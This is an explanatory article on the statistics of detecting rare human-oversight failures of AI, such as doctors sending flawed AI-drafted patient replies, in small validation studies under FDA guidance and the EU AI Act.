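# Can small-sample user testing detect rare failures of human oversight of AI?

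## Oversight failures and the studies meant to find them

Human oversight of AI means that a person checks an AI's outputs or actions and corrects, rejects or stops them when they are wrong. Doctors do this when they read an AI-drafted reply before sending it to a patient, and intensive-care nurses do it when they decide whether to believe a monitor's prediction of cardiac arrest. Before a regulator approves a medical device, the manufacturer usually watches a small number of people use it, often no more than a few dozen, to find out whether the design leads them into dangerous mistakes. Manufacturers now run the same kind of study on products that contain AI. But an AI may be wrong only once in hundreds or thousands of outputs, and the person checking may catch many of those errors, so a session with twenty participants can easily end without anyone missing an AI error.

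Suppose a patient who is gradually coming off a steroid tells her doctor through the clinic's portal that she feels dizzy. An AI drafts a reply that praises her for keeping to the schedule and tells her to go ahead with the next dose reduction. Dizziness at this stage can mean that her body is not yet making enough cortisol, and the draft should have told her to call the clinic that day. The draft is polite, fluent and mostly right, and the doctor, who has forty messages waiting, sends it.

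The case is invented, but its details are realistic. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) quotes sample replies that a research team wrote for such messages. One praises a patient's tapering and another tells the patient to call triage if dizzy. The invented draft includes the praise but omits the instruction. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports that the same team analysed 146,000 real conversations between patients and primary care physicians, and that the AI drafts relied on irrelevant or inaccurate medical details that physicians had to catch before sending. Doctors edit these drafts heavily, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found a near-universal need for edits in live pilots. But an edit is weak evidence that the doctor caught an error, since a doctor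 can shorten a draft and warm up its tone while leaving the wrong advice in place.

### Terms

An oversight failure occurs when the AI is wrong and the person responsible for checking it lets the error through. A doctor who introduces an error while editing an AI's correct draft has made an ordinary slip. If the draft was wrong and the doctor fixes it, oversight has worked.

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that the person should have rejected or checked further. It is more common than oversight failure because a doctor who sends drafts unread is overrelying every time, including the many times the draft is fine. Automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other available evidence such as the patient's chart, is one of several causes of overreliance. The doctor with forty messages may have trusted the machine too much, been tired, or not known about steroids and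 cortisol, and researchers cannot tell which from a count of failures alone.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer looks for signs of a problem among outputs that are mostly fine. The overseer can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm, and it is a bad idea to average these two kinds of mistake. If the AI errs in 1 draft of 200, a doctor who approves everything without looking handles 99.5% of drafts correctly but has a miss rate (the share of AI errors that the reviewer fails to catch) of 100%.

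*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relays four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Roughly, the overseer must be able to change the outcome, know enough to judge it, control their own conduct and intend to do the job. The doctor in the example could have rewritten the reply and opened the chart with one click, but probably lacked time and attention. That shortage is also the hardest condition to reproduce in a test, where participants know someone is watching and have nothing else to do.

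### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market) to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to automatically rely or over-rely on the system's output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

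Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names and, as far as they know, the first named in any EU law. They find the provision awkward in practice. The provider has the duty to enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer (the hospital, in the example) chooses the overseers and organises their work, and the research they review links the bias to individual, motivational and organisational causes as well as to design. A warning in the training material could plausibly satisfy the wording without lowering the miss rate. They also argue that it is difficult to prove the bias affected a given decision, because for many decisions nobody can establish what the unbiased answer would have been. This is less of a problem in a test than in court, since test designers can choose cases whose right answer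 they know.

Article 14 does not specify a number of test participants or a maximum miss rate, and it does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example of the latter. The legislators said they changed the dates because technical standards and the national bodies for assessing conformity were late. Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public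 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A tool that drafts patient messages might fall outside these requirements, depending on its intended purpose and whether it counts as a medical device.

### Design tests and the validation study

For an actual procedure, one has to look at the rules for medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets these rules, and its *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) describes two kinds of user testing with different purposes.

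Early design tests, or "formative evaluations", take place while the product is still changing. Testers can use mock-ups, let participants think aloud, and recruit the company's own employees. The tests are meant to find weaknesses while they are easy to fix. The FDA sets no number of participants for them. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy, gives five to eight as standard practice, and practitioners apply that figure to each user group. Larsen, in *Choosing Optimal Formative Usability Test Sample Size*, does not insist on an exact figure, because a team planning several rounds can adjust as it goes. That seems right for a test that produces a list of things to fix.

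In the validation study, the final test before approval, representative users perform critical tasks with the finished product. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. Participants may no longer think aloud, because people do not do so at work. Employees may not take part except in rare cases, and the FDA recommends a general minimum of 15 participants from each distinct user group. The British regulator's guidance, the MHRA's *Human factors and usability engineering* (2021), is similar in outline. It describes rounds of design testing until the maker is confident that the design is safe, then a final test, without prompts, on a product representative of the one it will launch. The FDA reissued its guidance in August 2026, but according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the changes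 mostly concern definitions and documentation and leave the expectations for validation testing unchanged.

*Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* is a fairly typical example of such a study for an AI product. Twenty-two intensive-care nurses in Seoul, tested one at a time, received 15 minutes of training that covered the prediction score, waited 10 minutes, and then worked through predefined scenarios. The FDA suggests a longer gap, of an hour or in some cases days, because people forget their training. In a study designed this way, a nurse sees a wrong prediction only if a scenario includes one.

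Validation studies look for use errors, which are user actions, or failures to act, that could lead to harm or to a result the manufacturer did not intend. The FDA's definition adds that device failure must not be the sole cause. Oversight failures fit this definition, though awkwardly, because the harm requires both a fault in the product, the AI's wrong draft, and a doctor who does not stop it. A manufacturer that treats every wrong draft as a software accuracy problem and every confusing button as a usability problem could miss failures that involve both the product and the doctor.

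These studies were also not designed to estimate error rates. The FDA asks manufacturers to analyse the results qualitatively, tracing each error to its root cause, and to set priorities by how severe the harm could be, because "probability is very difficult to determine for use errors". It says manufacturers should include rare but hazardous scenarios when the severity of the risk warrants it, but concedes that these can be hard to identify. The guidance therefore allows testers to present participants with rare situations deliberately.

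### How often an ordinary session contains a failure

The failure rate is the number of oversight failures per reviewed output:

failure rate = AI error rate × miss rate

This holds even if errors and misses are related, because the miss rate covers only cases in which the AI was wrong.

If an AI makes an error in 1 of 200 drafts and doctors miss 40% of those errors, oversight fails in 0.005 × 0.4 = 0.002 of drafts, or 1 in 500. Suppose 20 doctors in a validation study each review 18 ordinary drafts, for a total of 360 reviews. If the reviews are independent and equally risky, the chance of no failures is 0.998^360, or about 49%, so the study has about a 51% chance of producing at least one. There is a 16% chance (0.995^360) that none of the drafts contains an error, in which case the study doesn't test whether the doctors catch errors.

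A better AI makes the study less informative. If the AI errs in 1 of 10,000 drafts and doctors still miss 40% of the errors, the failure rate falls to 1 in 25,000 and the chance of seeing a failure in 360 reviews drops to about 1.4%. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what the errors do to patients. A hospital group whose doctors review 1,000 drafts a day would have a failure roughly every 25 days, compared with two a day with the less accurate AI.

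The failure rate depends on which drafts are counted. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the AI's drafts. The system produced a draft for every message, including the many that received no reply. Failures per draft generated would therefore look far lower than failures per draft reviewed, and only the second rate is much use for judging the reviewers. Doctors also discard some wrong drafts because they are long-winded, without noticing the error. No harm follows in the clinic, but these cases will turn out differently in a study where participants feel obliged to use the draft.

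### Three kinds of rarity

A failure rate of 1 in 500 can arise in different ways, and a test that works for one may be nearly useless for another. Each row of the table multiplies out to 1 in 500, and the last column gives the chance that the same study, 20 doctors with 18 ordinary drafts each, contains at least one failure.

| Kind of rarity | The AI is wrong in | Doctors miss | Chance of seeing a failure |
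|---|---|---|---|
| Rare AI errors | 1 draft in 400 | 80% of errors, whoever the doctor is | 51% |
| Rare misses | 1 draft in 10 | 2% of errors, whoever the doctor is | 51% |
| Clustered misses | 1 draft in 10 | every error for one doctor in 50, none for the rest | 29% |

When an AI seldom errs, oversight seldom fails, even though people usually miss the errors that do occur. An ordinary session has a 41% chance of containing no wrong draft, so it may not test whether doctors catch errors at all. If the designers instead gave each of the 20 doctors one wrong draft, they should expect about 16 to send it, which would make the problem obvious.

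In the reverse case, rare misses, the AI errs often but people seldom let an error through. The 360 reviews would contain about 36 wrong drafts, yet the study would still have only an even chance of observing a miss. Using one wrong draft per doctor would lower that chance to 33%. Notes that speech-recognition software writes for clinicians show something like this pattern. *For the record*, a review of such tools, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers evidently caught most of the errors, though 7.8% is hardly rare. According to the review, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is absent. The missing instruction to the dizzy patient is an omission, so a low average miss rate may be a poor guide to how often reviewers would miss it.

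Clustered misses come from unusual people or conditions. The fiftieth doctor in the table could equally be an ordinary doctor at the end of a night shift, or one reading drafts on a phone with the chart out of sight. The AI's error rate and the average miss rate are the same as for rare misses, but the chance of seeing a failure falls from 51% to 29% because the failures are concentrated among a few doctors, and a sample of 20 will probably not include them. Having each doctor read more drafts helps very little, because the chance of seeing a failure cannot exceed the chance that the sample includes a vulnerable doctor, which is about 33% for 20 doctors chosen at random. Only recruiting more doctors, or deliberately looking for vulnerable ones, will raise that limit.

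## Calculating what a few dozen participants can show

The number of participants a study needs depends on what the team wants to conclude. Testing a dozen people will usually reveal a mistake that one user in four makes. Showing that fewer than one user in a hundred makes a mistake takes about 300 people, all of whom avoid it. Showing that a redesign has halved a rare mistake can take several thousand.

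### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

Let p be the probability that a failure occurs in one participant's session. The session then passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, all n of them pass without one with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is what remains:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure occurs in | 15 people | 25 people | 50 people | 100 people |
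|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of sessions | 14% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 5% of sessions | 54% | 72% | 92% | 99% |
| 10% of sessions | 79% | 93% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 25% of sessions | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Testing 15 people, the FDA's general minimum per user group, will probably expose a problem that affects 10% of users but probably not one that affects 1%. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure, a team needs 11 people if it occurs in 25% of sessions, 29 at 10%, 59 at 5% and 299 at 1%.

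The meaning of p depends on what each doctor reviews in a session. If every doctor reviews one wrong draft, p is the miss rate. If every doctor reviews 18 ordinary drafts and oversight fails on 1 in 500 drafts, p is about 3.5%.

Israelski uses the same formula in *Basing Acceptance Criteria on Inferential Statistics versus Qualitative Analyses*, a set of slides he prepared as human factors director at the drug company AbbVie. He concludes that validation studies with 45 to 90 participants, plus extensive questioning, have a decent chance of detecting critical use errors. That holds for errors that a few per cent of users make. A study with 45 participants has a 90% chance of revealing an error that 5% of users make. For an error that 1% make, the chance is 36% with 45 participants and 60% with 90.

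All these figures assume that the observers recognise every failure. An unplanned error in an AI draft can look as plausible to an observer as to the doctor. If the observers recognise only half of the failures, a 10% problem is as hard to find as a 5% one, and the chance of finding it with 25 people drops from 93% to 72%. Someone with clinical knowledge therefore has to check every draft in the study, including those that no participant questioned.

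### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the study ends and every doctor has caught the error in front of them. The observed miss rate is zero, but a higher true rate could easily have produced the same result. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance of occurring. To find it, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*,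 recommended it to surgeons, many of whom were then claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations. They gave the rule for samples above 30, because the estimate is somewhat too high in smaller ones.

| Independent trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 45 | 6.4% | 6.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
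| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If 15 doctors each review one wrong draft and all of them catch the error, doctors in general could still be missing almost one error in five. Some statistics programs give an upper limit of 21.8% for the same data, because they reserve half of the 5% chance of error for a lower limit. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that when there are no failures, the lower limit is zero, so the "95%" interval actually has 97.5% confidence. A team should state which version it used.

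Hanley and Lippman-Hand give an example, which Winkler and colleagues retell, about a contrast agent that radiologists inject before a scan. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent covered 167 patients, none of whom reacted. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 1.8%, so it could still have caused serious reactions up to twelve times as often as the old one.

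Winkler and colleagues warn against treating the rule-of-three upper bound as an estimate. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using their best estimate of the rate put it at 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure made the danger to her look smaller. A team testing an AI product could make the same mistake by using the upper bound on the old interface's miss rate as its baseline, since any new interface would then look like an improvement. Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian analysis, which can give a much lower figure than the rule of three if there is good prior evidence.

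The upper bound also depends on what the team counts as a trial. If 20 doctors review 360 ordinary drafts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.8% per draft, even on the generous assumption that all the reviews are independent. At that rate, a hospital group that reviews 1,000 drafts a day could have up to about eight failures a day. Only the wrong drafts count as trials for the miss rate. If two of the 360 were wrong and the doctors caught both, the upper bound on the miss rate is 78%, and if none was wrong, it is 100%.

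*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment on how AI models behave when their tools fail at random, at various rates. At the three lowest rates, no tool failures occurred in any of the 90 test cells because there were too few trials. On a graph, that looks the same as an effect that has disappeared. The remedy was to check the number of failures behind each point. A report on an oversight study can likewise give the number of wrong outputs each participant reviewed.

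A clean result also does little to distinguish a rare failure from one that is twice as common. If thirty doctors each review one wrong draft, the chance that they all catch the error is 55% at a true miss rate of 2%, and 74% at 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AI safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts used to test whether a model produces harmful output. With 520 prompts, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it is very weak evidence for the lower rate. Between 1% and 0.5%, the same result is strong evidence for the lower rate, stronger than a single harmful output would be for the higher one. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of this size are useful for common harms but far too small for rare ones, and the same seems true of user tests.

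Kaur adds that, besides a large enough sample, a test needs cases that resemble those in real use, and success on them has to carry over to cases outside the test. The 6.4% bound from 45 doctors therefore applies only to errors like the ones they saw, under conditions like those of the test. It does not cover kinds of failure that never came up, a problem that *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) treats separately.

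### When some participants fail

Small samples are just as imprecise when a few people do fail. Suppose 18 of 20 doctors handle a wrong draft correctly. The observed success rate is 90%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. At a true rate of 68%, a group of 20 would score 18 or better about one time in 40, and at a true rate of 99% it would score 18 or worse about as rarely. The miss rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Products at those two extremes would be very different, but "90% of physicians identified the error" would accurately describe this result for either one.

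### Comparing two designs

Teams often want to know whether a change has helped, for example whether doctors miss fewer errors when the draft appears beside the patient's medication list. To find out, they would give one group the old interface and another the new one, then compare miss rates.

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, explain the two settings that such a comparison needs. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a difference when there is none. Power, usually 80% or 90%, is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size when it really exists. At 80% power, one study in five will miss a real improvement of that size. Their formula for two proportions p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, gives the number of people in each group. At 5% significance and 80% power it is:

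n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

If each doctor reviews one wrong draft, the study needs about 82 doctors per group to detect that the new interface cuts the miss rate from 40% to 20%, and about 2,300 per group to detect a cut from 2% to 1%. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives an intermediate example, in which distinguishing a 10% rate of repeat surgery from a 5% rate takes 433 patients per group.

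All three changes halve the rate, but in the formula n grows with the inverse square of the difference in percentage points. The study with 82 doctors per group would produce about 49 misses in total, and the one with 2,300 per group about 70. Both comparisons need a few dozen misses, and when misses are rare it takes thousands of doctors to produce that many.

With 20 doctors per group, the power to detect even the fall from 40% to 20% is only about 28%. A team that found "no significant difference" would have learned very little and would be wrong to report that the new design made no difference. Robotics researchers have the same difficulty. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, reports that success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ only by chance, and that about 356 independent trials per system are needed to tell them apart reliably.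 The survey also mentions a sequential test, which lets researchers stop once the answer is clear and reduces the number of trials by up to 32%. Even with that reduction, the 2% versus 1% comparison would need well over a thousand doctors per group.

When researchers cannot recruit enough people, Hickey and colleagues suggest calculating the statistical power of the available sample, pooling participants from several sites, or choosing an outcome that occurs more often. For example, an oversight study could record whether doctors opened the chart before approving a draft. That would give the team more events to count, but they would have to show separately that doctors who open the chart catch more errors.

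### Assuming that the product is safe, or that it is not

A test of a single product has to start with a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the data contradict it. With a small sample, the choice of null hypothesis can determine the result in advance.

Israelski describes an optimistic and a pessimistic version. In the optimistic one, the team assumes that at least 90% of users can complete a task and looks for evidence against this. He gives a sample size of 15 to 25 participants. With 20 participants, his table allows up to four failures before the team must reject the assumption. But a product with which one user in five fails the task would pass this test about 63% of the time. Israelski reserves such pass marks for tasks that are not safety-critical, and it would be a bad idea to use them in a study of missed AI errors.

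Under the pessimistic version, the team assumes that fewer than 90% of users succeed and has to show otherwise, which he says takes more than 50 to 80 participants. He adds that such a study can end without a single failure and still not justify a claim of good usability. After 20 sessions without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 13.9%, so a rate above 10% remains possible. To make the claim, the manufacturer would need 29 participants if none fails, 46 if one fails and 76 if three fail.

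Israelski defends the optimistic version by arguing that a product reaches its final test after several rounds of design testing, each of which improved it, and that the participants in all those rounds add up to a large sample. This is reasonable for a confusing button, because every participant in every round had a chance to press it. The argument applies to AI errors only if the earlier rounds also included wrong outputs and the developers have not replaced the model since.

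The FDA avoids the choice by not accepting numerical pass marks for critical tasks. According to Israelski, manufacturers used to "game the system" by reporting that they had beaten their targets without explaining the risk from the failures they had observed. Manufacturers now have to analyse each failure and ask participants about difficulties, even on tasks that went well. Israelski also considers this less burdensome for manufacturers, because studies with the statistical power of clinical trials would need hundreds or thousands of participants. The approach is a good way to learn from failures that occur. But if none occurs and participants report no problems in the interviews, a regulator who accepts the result is in effect relying on the optimistic assumption.

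### Why more cases do not replace more people

The upper bound requires independent trials, so a team that cannot recruit 299 doctors cannot get the same bound by asking 20 doctors to review 15 wrong drafts each. That would give 300 trials, but reviews by the same doctor are not independent. For example, a doctor who never opens the chart will miss most of the errors that contradict it.

The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes*, which deals with patients who attend the same clinic, defines it as the variance between clusters divided by the total variance. Here each doctor is a cluster. If ρ is 0, knowing how a doctor handled one error is no help in predicting how they will handle the next. If ρ is 1, each doctor catches either every error or none. With m errors per doctor, the team divides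 the number of reviews by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 20 doctors with 4 errors each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so the 80 reviews count as about 42 independent ones. Adding more errors per doctor soon stops helping:

| Errors per doctor | Reviews by 20 doctors | Count as about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 42 |
| 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 64 |

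The 20 doctors' reviews can never count as more than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent reviews, however many errors each doctor sees. Eighty doctors reviewing one error each would provide 80.

If the doctors caught all 80 errors, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 3.7% with 80 independent reviews and about 7% with an effective sample of 42. The 7% is approximate because the design effect describes the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no misses. If misses are fully clustered (ρ = 1), the 80 reviews count as 20 and the bound is 13.9%.

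If nobody misses anything, the team also cannot estimate ρ from its own study, because there is no variation to divide between and within doctors, so it has to take ρ from earlier studies. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* cautions that design effects do not carry over easily to other settings, because they depend on the number of people in each cluster. It also cautions that published values of ρ differ, possibly because the populations and settings differ. It seems safest to calculate the bound for several plausible values, including ρ = 1, which means counting people.

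The same thing can happen with the drafts. If all 20 doctors review the same four wrong drafts, the study contains only four errors, and if these happen to be easy to catch, every doctor may do well. A team can reduce this problem with little extra work by preparing a larger set of errors and giving different ones to different doctors. *Physical AI* similarly suggests that when a robot's results vary mainly from site to site, testing at more sites may help more than repeating the training with different random seeds.

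### Very low failure rates

Aviation engineers ran into these limits decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how far failure-free testing could support a claim to meet such a requirement. For an observer who knows only that a program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of one in the next 1,000. To have an even chance of running for the next billion hours without a failure, the program would first have to complete a billion hours of failure-free testing.

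If 360 draft reviews in a user test pass without a failure, and there is no other evidence, then by the same formula the chance that the next 1,000 reviews (one day's work for the hospital group) will also pass is about 360/1,360, or 26%.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started from the detection formula, with p as the chance that a program fails on each input. They calculated how long engineers would have to wait, on average, to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The wait was 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

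Engineers have proposed several ways round the problem, such as having separate teams write two versions of a program so that one can catch the other's mistakes. If each version fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on only 1 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini report that the gain in experiments was much smaller. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

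Having two people check an AI's output, as Article 14 requires for remote biometric identification, helps less when both find the same errors hard to catch. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors on average, but misses 55% of the hardest tenth and 5% of the rest. Even if they work separately, both will miss about 3.3% of errors, more than three times the 1% that independence would imply. Butler and Finelli object to assuming independence because, at very low failure rates, no feasible experiment could confirm it.

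Littlewood and Strigini show that when engineers fix failures as they appear, each improvement takes longer than the last, because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the fix. Similarly, if a message-drafting tool gets a revised warning or a new model, earlier test results may no longer apply.

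Butler and Finelli allow one exception. If a program receives inputs rarely in service and a computer can run through them quickly, engineers may be able to test enough of them. In *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheaper computing has made much longer tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test itself is sound, for instance whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They still consider their original argument valid, but they object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, beyond which testing is useless. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can practically collect.

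*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical class of software, but also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if the evidence falls short of the requirement, someone has to decide openly whether to accept a less strict requirement, use the system with limited confidence in it, or not use it.

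Few people would hold a doctor who checks patient messages to one failure in a billion, but even a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 reviewed drafts would take 29,956 independent reviews without a failure to show at 95% confidence. In a study with 20 doctors, that is about 1,500 drafts each. Software can be tested faster than real time, but doctors who hurry through 1,500 drafts will probably read them less carefully than they would at work.

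## Judging the claim that 15 users find most problems

The claim that 15 users find at least 90%, and on average 97%, of the problems in a product comes from one experiment on timesheet software. The percentages leave out every problem that none of the experiment's 60 participants ran into. A manufacturer that has tested 15 people can cite the claim to defend that number. If the claim held for oversight failures, a validation study of this minimum size would be nearly enough.

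### From five users to fifteen

In the early 1990s the usability researchers Virzi, and then Nielsen and Landauer, put the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n to a second use, estimating the share of a product's usability problems that n users will reveal. In this problem-discovery model, p is the average probability that one user runs into a given problem. Nielsen and Landauer put p at about 0.3 for websites, which gives 83% of problems for five users and 99.5% for 15. *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, 2013) describes how this became a rule of thumb. Going from five users to 15 triples the cost of the test but reveals less than a quarter more problems, so designers stopped at five. Stopping there is a sensible way to spend money on a website that the team will change and test again.

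The five-user rule did not hold up well in other studies. Borsci and colleagues cite Spool and Schroeder, who tested four websites with 49 people in 2001 and needed far more than five to find 85% of the problems. They also cite a 2007 study that found only 35% of problems. Of the 50 later works they examined that cite Nielsen and Landauer, 31 simply adopted the rule, including nine of the 11 from outside the field of human-computer interaction.

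Researchers still cite versions of this claim for medical devices. In *A Summative Usability Evaluation of an Infusion Pump Through Simulation-Based Testing*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a finished pump with 12 nurses in Tianjin and cited earlier literature for the claim that five to eight participants detect 80–90% of usability problems. The study was useful, since the nurses failed 36 operations and came close to an unacceptable risk in nine more, but its results don't show how many problems they did not encounter.

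The figure of 15 comes from a critique of the five-user rule. In *Beyond the five-user assumption*, Faulkner (2003) had 60 people with varying levels of computer experience use the same software and listed every problem they ran into. She then drew 100 random subsets of each size from the 60 and calculated how much of the list each subset would have found.

| Users in the subset | Worst of 100 subsets | Average |
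|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

Faulkner's point was that some subsets of five users found 99% of the listed problems while others found barely half. A team that tests only five people doesn't know what share of the problems it has found.

The FDA reprinted these results in Appendix B of its 2016 guidance, where it explains its minimum of 15 participants per user group. According to Citeline's *Human Factors*, the trade press reported in May 2009 that the agency expected at least 15, two years before the FDA published the draft of that guidance. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2014), in *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices?*, report that the draft also mentioned a minimum of 25 for particular products such as infusion pumps, and suggested testing as many people as budgets and schedules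 allow. In the 2016 version, the FDA says the minimum could be higher for specific device types.

### What "known problems" leaves out

The percentages in Faulkner's table are shares of known problems, meaning those that at least one of the 60 participants encountered. A problem that affects 1% of users had only a 45% chance of being included, and one that affects 1 user in 1,000 had a 6% chance. Problems that no participant encountered count neither as found nor as overlooked, so the percentages would be the same however many of them the software had.

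This also explains part of the levelling-off. All 60 users together find 100% of the list by construction, so the curve has to flatten as it approaches that total. The FDA notes that 30 users found on average less than two percentage points more than 15 did.

The table does show that the listed problems were mostly common. If only one of the 60 people met a problem, a random subset of 15 will miss it three times out of four. The subsets of 15 missed only 3% of the list on average, so at most about 4% of the listed problems can have affected just one person. The result would not carry over to a product whose dangerous problems each affect one user in several hundred.

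Two smaller cautions apply. The 90% is the worst result among 100 subsets, and the next subset drawn would have roughly a 1 in 100 chance of being worse. Borsci and colleagues also object in their 2013 review that other researchers cannot access Faulkner's primary data, so it is hard to know how far to rely on the study.

### The FDA's own reservations

The FDA does not claim that a sample of 15 is statistically correct. In Appendix B, it lists three assumptions behind published sample-size estimates: the probability of encountering a problem is fixed and known, every participant is equally likely to encounter it, and encountering one problem does not change the chance of encountering another. It then says that "none of these assumptions reflects the real world".

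All three fail for doctors checking AI drafts. Nobody knows in advance how likely a doctor is to overlook a missing instruction. A doctor who treats many patients on steroids is less likely to overlook a missing instruction about cortisol than a colleague who rarely sees such patients. Failures also occur together, as with the doctor who never opens the chart and so can miss several errors at once.

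Before testing, manufacturers cannot easily estimate the quantities that a sample-size formula needs, and sometimes cannot estimate them at all. The FDA therefore calls 15 participants a "practical minimum", because that many should detect most of the problems in an interface at a bearable cost. It also says that manufacturers should work out their own sample size from their preliminary analyses. This is a defensible way to set a minimum, but a company that quotes the 97% as evidence about its own product is claiming more than the FDA does.

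The August 2026 revision does not seem to have changed any of this. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, mentions no change to the sample size but reports that the FDA deleted the old Appendix A, which contained a model report. The appendix on sample size may now have a different letter, so a citation to "Appendix B" could be ambiguous without the year. In May 2026, the FDA issued separate guidance on what to include in marketing submissions, which the Federal Register notice (2026) describes as a complement to the older guidance.

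### Why an average hides the rare problems

Suppose a product has 100 problems. Fifty are obvious, and each affects half of all users. The other fifty each affect 1 user in 50. The average p is (0.5 + 0.02)/2 = 0.26, so the formula predicts that 15 users will find 1 − 0.74^15, or 99%, of the problems.

| | p | Problems | Found by 15 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Rare | 0.02 | 50 | 13 |
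| All | 0.26 on average | 100 | 63 |

Fifteen users would actually find 63% of the problems, and only 26% of the rare ones. Finding 90% of the rare ones would take 114 users. The prediction is far too high because common problems account for nearly all the encounters and so raise the average encounter rate, but each problem can be discovered only once.

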